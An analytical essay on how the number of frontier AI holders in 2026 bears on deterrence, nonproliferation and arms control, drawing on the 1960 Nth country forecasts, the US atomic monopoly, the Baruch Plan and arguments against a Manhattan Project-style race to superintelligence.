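# How the number of frontier AI holders changes prospects for deterrence and control

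## What counts as holding frontier AI, and how many hold it now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of economic and military power. Since the late 1950s, strategists have asked whether deterrence becomes less stable, and arms limitation agreements harder to reach, as more states acquire nuclear weapons. The same questions now arise for AI, but answering them requires a count of holders, which is harder to make for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while the number of parties that hold frontier AI in late 2026 could be one, two, three, fourteen or unknowable, depending on how holding is defined.

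### Terms

A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. Compute is the processing power this takes, measured in operations or chips. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which Chatham House, a policy institute in London, defines as "the learned parameters of a trained model that determine the model's behaviour". Anyone with the file and enough chips to load it on can run the model. Training a frontier system takes a very large cluster of chips, although the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Running a copy takes far fewer chips. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell access.

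A holder is a state or company that can train a frontier system, or that has a copy it can run and modify without anyone's permission.

Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more from it than they gain. In the simplest model, an attacker gains G with probability p and loses L to retaliation with probability q. Deterrence holds as long as qL is greater than pG, so it can fail because the punishment is too mild or because the attacker doubts that it will come. Nuclear strategists also look for crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis. It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack, which is the main reason for putting missiles on submarines. Arms-race stability means that no side gains by building up faster than its rivals.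 Crisis stability can exist without arms-race stability. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads long after each could be confident of its ability to strike back.

Arms control means agreed limits on what the parties may build, hold or do, such as the Soviet-American treaties on long-range missiles. Nonproliferation means trying to keep a capability that some parties already have from spreading to others. The standard example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most non-nuclear states have signed. A new holder is by definition a failure of nonproliferation, and it also adds a party whose consent the others need for arms control.

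### Counting companies, states, copies and customers

| What one counts | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies at the very front | Three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Companies at the front or some months behind it | About fourteen: those three, Meta, SpaceXAI and nine Chinese developers |
| States with jurisdiction over these companies | Two: the United States and China |
| Parties able to run a downloaded model from just behind the front | Unknown |
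| Customers | Hundreds of millions, none of them holders |

When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). That ranking is the basis for a count of three, which may not last. In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the firm's index of general ability. By 17 July six companies did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), the Chinese company Moonshot AI (57), Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (54), and Meta and the Chinese company Z AI (51 each). Google was not among them because its flagship model was running late, as Shao (2026) reported in Fortune. Artificial Analysis (2026) still placed Google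 seventh on 4 September, eleven weeks before ranking it third. Leads at the top have also become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

The wider figure of fourteen comes from moving the cut-off back by some months. In November 2026 the top twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* came from nine Chinese developers: Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z AI, InclusionAI, Xiaomi, Alibaba, StepFun and MiniMax. Adding the five American companies gives fourteen. The scores have no natural break that could serve as a cut-off. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

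The number is more stable if we count states. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* treats the United States and China as the two leading hubs, and a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* credits France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates with notable contributions. Most other countries depend on foreign suppliers even for computers. Chatham House describes their cloud computing as almost entirely reliant on American providers, and notes that the Stargate UAE data centre depends on partnerships with the US, the chip designer Nvidia and OpenAI. If "frontier" means only the top-ranked model, the United States would be the only holder, because Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries shows that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American.

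Holders of frontier AI become hard to count once the models can be downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, ranked third in the world in July, three points below the leader. Earlier open models attracted attention but were not used for much work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes so far as to say that no one used DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025, for anything of economic value. It says that Kimi K3 and Z AI's GLM 5.3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

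Running a large model takes much more hardware than storing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in November, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fit on a 2.8-terabyte consumer hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips. Smaller models need much less hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about a fifteenth as many parameters and scores 320, compared with 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same scale. A chart discussed on programmer Simon Willison's weblog shows DeepSeek V4 Flash scoring 50 on the Intelligence Index at roughly three cents a task. American firms such as Databricks and Modal already run Chinese models for their customers. Any government with a modest data centre could do the same, but nobody knows how many have.

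Customers, unlike holders, can lose access to a model when its developer switches it off. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the top-ranked public model, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from it and from the related Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Because it could not readily separate the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* notes that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable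 5 as first in its ranking and "currently unavailable".

The Commerce Department then cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It relaxed the remaining controls at the end of the month, when Fable 5 came back worldwide. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

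For strategic purposes, holding a capability means having it without the risk that someone else will cut off access. A foreign ministry that had built its work on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model in an afternoon, while one that downloaded Kimi K3 a month later ran no such risk. The Fable 5 episode also makes it harder to count companies as holders, because a government decided which of Anthropic's own staff could use the model even though Anthropic kept the weights throughout. It seems most sensible to choose what to count based on the question being asked. States make threats of force, so an analysis of deterrence should count states and allow for possible copies of the models. A race to build the next model is largely between companies, so an analysis of that race should count companies.

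### The distance between the United States and China

One or two states hold frontier AI, depending on how far China is behind the United States. Published estimates of that gap range from about two to eight months.

Some estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models compare test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top models from each country 2.7% apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These figures do not form a single series, because 6% could not be a record low in June if the same measure had shown 2.7% in April. They are also hard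 to interpret, because on a test where every good model scores near the maximum, the gap will be small however different the models are.

A more useful measure is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap staying between four and fourteen months. Its comparison of open and closed models finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also finds a four-month lag.

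How far a model appears to trail the frontier depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart that pairs each open model with the earliest closed model to reach the same Artificial Analysis score, puts it 2.2 months behind. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, which may account for part of the difference. CAISI also belongs to one of the two governments in the contest.

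The gap looks wider on some dangerous skills than on general ability. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that the model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks. This is a second-hand account of one test. If it is right, a model can be three points from the top of a general ranking and still lack much of what a military planner would care about.

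The most recent outlook is less favourable to China than the summer's headlines. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote on 27 November that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could widen the lag to nine months. Four to eight months seems a reasonable range for late 2026. The true lag may be greater, because all these comparisons use public models and leave out those that American laboratories keep in-house.

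How much a lag of that size matters depends on the danger. If the concern is who first builds superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, then half a year could decide the outcome and China might not count as an equal. If the concern is a model good enough to help with a serious cyberattack, the size of the lead hardly matters, because a party with such a model keeps that capability even when others have better models.

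### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

States become nuclear powers one at a time, after years of industrial work, whereas the release of an open-weight model can add an unknown number of frontier AI holders in a day, and nobody can recall the file afterwards. There is also no outward sign that a new holder has appeared. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces from the Soviet Union's secret first bomb test, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe it had happened. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, and that even the side that builds it will be slow to recognize it.

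AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. The scientists who made the first bombs worked in isolation under state control, while private companies lead in AI and many of them publish what they make. Unlike plutonium, AI has customers everywhere, so cutting off a rival's access also cuts off hospitals, banks and software firms. In June, Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw.

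Some scholars think these differences invalidate the nuclear comparison, which had become common by 2023. That year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Michael Horowitz call the analogy "conceptually flawed" on three grounds.

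Kahn and Horowitz distinguish AI from nuclear technology in three ways. First, AI has uses across the whole economy and is not itself a weapon, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and nuclear technology matters politically mainly because of the bomb. Second, AI is less excludable, meaning that access to it is harder to control, because it has no essential ingredient like the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. Chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones with machines from one Dutch company, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. Kahn and Horowitz conclude that controls can delay the spread of AI but not prevent it. Third, AI's value rises gradually with its performance, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one transforms its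 position. They would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Later events partly support their view. A Chinese company with restricted access to the best chips reached third place in the world and then gave the model away. But the November forecasts of a widening gap suggest that chips are easier to keep from rivals than their view allowed. They also concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, which would give AI the all-or-nothing quality they say it lacks today, though they regard this idea as ambiguous and unproven.

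They object specifically to transferring nuclear institutions to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use that history for other purposes. They borrow its vocabulary to describe how rivals affect one another, or look for nuclear policies that would fail if applied to AI. Neither use requires the technologies to be alike. Hatz considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI because the two differ. The Modern War Institute essay takes a similar position from a military perspective. It considers nuclear deterrence theory unrivaled in strategic thought on matters such as mutual vulnerability and escalation, and advises reading it with discernment. Eoin McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, likewise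 finds both irrelevant and valuable parallels in the history of arms control.

Hatz has the stronger argument about incentives. Whether a state gains by striking first depends on what it expects to win and lose, whether the target is a missile silo or a data centre. But Hatz's reply does not fully answer the point that holding frontier AI is a matter of degree. Much of the nuclear literature treats holding nuclear weapons as a yes-or-no matter and asks what changes when the number of holders goes from two to three or from five to ten. With AI, a party can be four months behind in general ability, further behind in hacking, and unable to tell which of these gaps its rivals have noticed. Conclusions that depend only on rivals fearing one another may still hold, but those that require everyone to know and agree on who holds frontier AI have much weaker support.

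## How many nuclear powers did the Nth country studies expect, and why were there fewer?

At the start of 1958 three states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Strategists used N for the unknown number of further states that might get them, and called the question of what would happen as N grew the Nth country problem. The best-known forecasts of the next five years put N far too high. They counted the countries that could build a bomb, and most of those countries decided not to build one.

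### What the forecasters counted

In 1958 the National Planning Association (NPA), a private research body in Washington, published a general forecast, *1970 Without Arms Control*. *The Politics of 1970* (Arnold, 1958) summarised its prediction that new technology would drastically rearrange military and political institutions by 1970. The count of countries came from a small group of scientists who worked under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1958. Davidon, Kalkstein and Hohenemser (1960) wrote the technical report, which the NPA published as *The Nth country problem and arms control*.

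The survey assessed whether each non-nuclear country had the industry and scientists to make a weapon. Denis Healey, a British Labour MP who later became defence secretary, gives the results in *The Race Against the H-Bomb* (1960). Besides France, eleven countries could produce weapons within five years with their existing resources: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight more could do so if they found more scientists: Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland and Yugoslavia. Another six would probably need industrial help as well: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Spain and South Africa. With France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960, the total is 26.

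Mostly it was commentators who inferred that countries able to build the bomb would build it. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist writing in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), observed that states had so far joined the "nuclear club" in the order of their technological and economic capability. Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. He was generalising from four countries, all victors of the Second World War that saw themselves as great powers.

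Doty was more careful, expecting the nuclear club to grow much faster unless international agreements or unusual national self-restraint prevented it. He also thought most of the smaller powers had no sound strategic reason to join, because a few bombs could not seriously threaten a superpower. He expected that any that joined anyway would do so for prestige.

Other studies were less concerned with counting nuclear powers. Fred Iklé's "Nth Countries and Disarmament" (1960) considered the spread of nuclear weapons together with disarmament proposals. In "Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country" (1961), RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter approached the question of the next nuclear power by analysing the security needs of America's European allies. According to Brad Roberts in The National Interest's *Rethinking N+1*, Wohlstetter argued that an American nuclear guarantee could meet those needs,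 supported by export controls and modest arms control measures. On this view, the number of nuclear powers depended partly on American policy.

The most famous numbers came from President Kennedy, who said in March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He was expressing a fear and did not explain how he arrived at the numbers. Robert Gard, a retired American general, cites a higher version, in which Kennedy feared 25 nuclear states as early as the 1970s.

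American intelligence officials made a less dramatic forecast in a *National Intelligence Estimate* of the period, since published by the State Department. They predicted that nuclear weapons would spread gradually to "some additional countries" if there was no effective disarmament agreement. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of such forecasts and found them persistently inaccurate. Most were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts.

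### Who got the bomb

The dates below, apart from North Korea's, come from Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*. Dates marked "about" are estimates for states that had not openly tested a weapon by then.

| State | First test or weapon | Place in the 1960 survey |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Already nuclear |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Already nuclear |
| Britain | 1952 | Already nuclear |
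| France | 1960 | Able within five years |
| China | 1964 | Able within five years |
| Israel | about 1967 | Not listed |
| India | 1974 | Able within five years |
| South Africa | about 1979, since dismantled | Would need industrial help |
| Pakistan | about 1987 | Not listed |
| North Korea | 2006 | Not listed |

Nine of these ten states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them at the start of the 1990s. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up and had given them up by 1996.

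Kennedy's figures were too high for 1970, when there were six nuclear powers, and further off for 1975, when there were seven. The 1960 survey did not claim to be a prediction, and it would have been a poor one. Of the twelve countries in its first group, only France and China had tested a weapon by 1965. India tested one in 1974, and the other nine never did. None of the eight countries in the second group built a bomb.

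Capability was a poor guide to which states would acquire weapons, as well as to which would not. The survey missed three of the seven states that have acquired them since 1960: Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Healey did mention Israel as a country that might succeed with French help, but Pakistan and North Korea were too poor to rank near the top of any inventory of industrial strength.

### Why most of the capable countries abstained

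A lack of design knowledge did not stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. Between 1964 and 1967 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether three young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience could produce a credible bomb design from public information. The laboratory concluded that they had succeeded.

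Wohlstetter returned to the forecasts in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Wohlstetter and Wohlstetter 2009). He thought the forecasters had assumed that countries able to get nuclear weapons would do so, roughly in order of competence, and had neglected the reasons for and against. Alliances and security guarantees reduced demand for the weapons among the most likely candidates, and a weapons programme cost more and carried more risk than most forecasters had recognised.

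But the slow spread did not reassure him, because civilian nuclear programmes were bringing many countries closer to a bomb without breaking any agreement. It would then take less for them to build one. This latent capacity, the ability to build a weapon without having chosen to, can grow for years while the number of nuclear powers stays the same.

Kincade found the same gap between ability and desire twenty years later. Bomb designs, materials and delivery systems had all become easier to get, yet the number of states trying to get weapons had levelled off and begun to fall. By his dates, three states became nuclear powers in the first decade after 1945, two in each of the next two decades, and one in each of the two after that. He suggested that a prototype was getting easier to build, but a force that a state could deploy and protect was getting harder. Domestic politics, cost and a new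 generation of leaders also discouraged states from seeking the bomb. If this was right, policies that only denied technology to would-be nuclear states were targeting their ability to build weapons when their desire for them mattered more.

Later events contradicted some of Kincade's evidence. He classed India and Pakistan as having suspended their programmes just short of a deployable force, but both tested weapons in 1998 and went on to build arsenals. But of the four states he named as still seeking a weapon (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea), only North Korea has obtained one. Demand for nuclear weapons fell across most of the world, though not among the few states with the strongest reasons to want them.

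Roberts sorts states into three groups that fit this record. Determined states will accept almost any sacrifice to get weapons. Dabblers keep a programme going without a pressing need for it. Disinterested states, the great majority, could often build weapons but do not try. A survey like the NPA's would list a determined state, a dabbler such as Taiwan, and Japan together if their laboratories were equally good.

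In *The Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) criticizes the experts more broadly and blames the word "proliferation". The word comes from biology, where cells multiply by themselves, and Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. The metaphor leaves out political choice and encourages what Pelopidas calls capacity determinism, the belief that any state able to get the bomb will get it.

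It also leads experts to remember the states that surprised them by acquiring weapons and forget those that surprised them by giving up. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after international inspections had ended. When no nuclear weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that Iraq had moved or destroyed them.

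His figures are his best evidence. Even on the most pessimistic count, only 39 states have ever done nuclear work that might have led to a weapon, about a fifth of UN members. Of those that wanted the bomb, 28 gave up and ten succeeded. Switzerland and Sweden both did military nuclear work and then stopped.

Pelopidas's argument about research reactors is weaker. He notes that more states stopped their nuclear activities after acquiring a reactor than before, and infers that a reactor does not make a bomb more likely. But that inference depends on how many states reached each stage. If nearly every state with a programme had a reactor, most of those that quit would have had one too.

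### Whether the forecasts were warnings

In fairness to the forecasters, a warning can look like a bad prediction if it leads people to prevent what it warns of. Most of them said what would happen if governments did nothing, and governments then did a good deal. The NPA survey was part of a case for arms control, and the intelligence estimate was explicitly conditional. Kennedy signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests five months after his March 1963 warning, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

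This is probably part of the explanation. Kennedy's fear did influence policy, and it would be odd to fault his forecast because the policy succeeded. But the survey's five-year window closed in 1965, three years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so the treaty cannot explain why ten of the twelve countries in the survey's first group did not test a weapon in that time. American guarantees could explain some of these cases, since several of the ten were NATO members or, like Japan, had their own defence treaty with the United States.

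Guarantees do not explain everything either. Britain and France built weapons although they had American protection, as Pelopidas points out, while Libya and South Africa eventually gave up their programmes without it. Sweden and Switzerland also went without weapons, although they were neutral. Many of the governments that abstained would probably have done so anyway, and prevention probably stopped some of the others, but nobody can say exactly how many belong in each group. Treating every failed forecast as a successful warning also has a weakness, because no outcome could then show that the forecasters were wrong about what states wanted.

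### Capacity and choice in AI

A survey of AI modeled on the NPA's would list the states and companies that have the chips, capital and staff to train a frontier system. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Chips and staff were the largest items, each costing tens of millions of dollars for a model such as GPT-4. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total for the models they examined closely. Export controls on chips are a further barrier for Chinese companies.

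These barriers are very different for a party that only wants to match a level of ability somebody else has already reached, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is about a threefold fall each year, though the estimates ranged from less than twofold to more than fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated a fall of about sixfold a year.

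California's frontier AI law begins to apply to training runs above 10^26 operations. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *a*^*t* operations after *t* years. With *a* equal to six, that is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the original run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The table compares the falling cost of matching that model with the cost of staying at the frontier, if spending there keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

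| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match the original model | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Cost of matching the original model | $140 million | $23 million | $4 million |
| Cost of a run at the front | $140 million | $330 million | $800 million |

These figures cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, experiments and failed runs, so a real entrant would need several times as much. After two years, the last two rows still differ by a factor of about 200. Many companies, universities and governments could find $4 million, but very few could find $800 million and then a larger sum the following year. The number of parties with the original capability can therefore multiply while the number holding frontier AI stays at two or three, because the frontier has moved.

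Algorithmic progress does much less for a party trying to catch the leaders. The leaders benefit from better methods too, so a follower needs about as much compute as they use even if it knows all those methods, and more if it doesn't. Spending on training runs also may not keep growing at the old rate. If the leaders advance mainly through better methods, their runs need not get much larger, and the main barrier becomes the knowledge of a fairly small number of researchers. That barrier may be less secure than a shortage of chips, since researchers change employers and ideas leak.

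The sixfold figure may also overstate progress for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain depends on scale, so progress for small models has been much slower than the headline estimates imply. A developer with a small budget might then wait longer than two years for its $4 million model, which would slow the spread of a fixed capability but not reverse it.

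The nuclear forecasts failed because most capable countries did not want the bomb enough, but lack of interest probably won't limit the number of AI holders in the same way. Governments saved money and trouble by going without nuclear weapons, whereas going without AI means giving up a useful product. No treaty requires anyone to abstain from AI, and AI has no equivalent of the expensive missile force that, in Kincade's account, put states off nuclear weapons. Counting who could have an AI capability that is a year or two old may therefore predict how many will have it much better than the same method predicted the number of nuclear powers in 1960.

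Choice matters more at the frontier. Germany, Japan and Britain could each pay for an $800 million training run, but none has a leading developer. They have latent capacity in roughly Wohlstetter's sense and have mostly been content to buy access from American companies, much as most NATO members relied on American weapons. Healey thought the main rational reason Britain and France were building their own nuclear weapons was doubt about the American guarantee. The two-week suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave America's customers a comparable reason for doubt, but whether they act on it will also depend on what their rivals do.

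Healey also wrote that a nuclear power could give or sell finished weapons to other countries. In 1960 he thought America's allies were as likely to get nuclear weapons this way as by building their own. This did not happen, because the nuclear powers kept control of their weapons. AI developers, however, routinely give away finished models by releasing their weights, as with Kimi K3.

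## Would a single holder be safer than several?

If each new holder adds a possible enemy and a possible accident, the safest number of holders might be one. The United States is the only state that has ever had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates that monopoly from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In those four years, the United States gained much less from its monopoly than many of its officials had expected.

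### What the American monopoly achieved

Some officials in Washington called the atomic bomb "the winning weapon" and thought it would give them leverage over the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also took a hard line at first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that by December 1945 he had realised the bomb was not helping in negotiations and adopted a plan for international control. The United States and the Soviet Union went on quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. On 24 June 1948, the Soviet Union banned all traffic into West Berlin, although it was more than a year from having a bomb (McCauley, *Cold War 1949–1953*).

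The monopoly may have worked better as a deterrent. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019), a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, finds that Soviet leaders feared the monopoly. They did not attack the aircraft that supplied Berlin during the blockade, which they lifted in 1949. But Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects and thought a large army could make up for not having one. The United States could believably threaten to answer an invasion of Western Europe with atomic bombs, but not to use them over the government of Poland.

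The United States also had very few bombs. In January 1946 its military planners assumed they could use 196 bombs, but the country had about seven. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. The generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted international control. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for attacking. One audience member recalled him saying that America should strike first because two nuclear superpowers would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war. His argument depended on that later war being certain, and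 it has not happened.

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because the public was tired of war, Soviet troops could have overrun much of Europe in response, and planners did not know where many of their targets were. Planners also thought they had time, and in one war plan they assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence and a more alarmed view of Soviet progress could have made a strike realistic. American restraint therefore depended partly on ignorance, which is a reason to doubt that better monitoring would calm an AI race.

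### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed replacing the American atomic monopoly with an international one. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while countries could run civilian power stations under licence. The committee thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be what Bernard Baruch later called, in a speech, an "unambiguous danger signal" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

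Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate at the United Nations, added penalties. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the committee had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the Security Council.

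He also set an order of steps, with a survey of uranium supplies early on and then a working control system with penalties. Only then would the United States stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. His plan would keep the veto and have each country punish violators under its own laws.

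| Order of steps | Position if the agreement collapsed halfway |
|---|---|
| Baruch: survey and control, then disarmament | The United States has its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium |
| Gromyko: disarmament, then control | The United States has no bombs, and nobody has checked what the Soviet Union is building |

Neither side could safely make its concessions first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with an agreement.

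The argument over the veto took up much of the negotiation but mattered less than that suggests, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could take any action, including war, whatever the Security Council did. Acheson and Wallace made this point at the time. Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to give way.

The UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped them. But Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November, as David Holloway shows in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Holloway doubts that this meant Stalin wanted a deal, because Stalin had launched a crash programme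 to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

### Arguments for and against one AI holder

An AI developer with no rival could stop to test a model without being overtaken. Regulators would have only one organisation to inspect, and they could treat any other large training run as a sign of cheating, as Baruch hoped to do with atomic plants. No third party could provoke a war between holders. An accident would also be less likely. If each holder independently has a 5% risk of losing control of its system, the risk that at least one loses control is 5% with one holder and 14% with three.

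Most of these benefits arrive only once the monopoly is secure, and trying to secure it is itself dangerous. Other states would expect the holder to dominate them and would have a reason to act first, by attack, theft or sabotage. No authority now stands above states, but a state with a decisive lead could become one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a change "from anarchy to hierarchy". The paper also notes that at most one party could win a race to superintelligence, and the winner might not be the United States.

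A sole holder would also lack outsiders who could catch its mistakes. When several developers build comparable systems, one may notice a flaw that another missed. The people running a single project, especially a secret one, can be badly wrong about it. In 1946, American planners overestimated their own country's stock of atomic bombs 28-fold because the true number was kept secret from them.

### The Manhattan Trap

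In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to this line of thinking. It accepts two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence for the sake of argument, and argues that anyone who believes both should not race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

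They begin with war. A decisive advantage would have to cancel other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before it finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, and they reject each:

- Its rivals might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have nobody to race.
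- It might hide the project, but the buildings, power use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the choice worse. If rivals can steal the research, the American lead disappears. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

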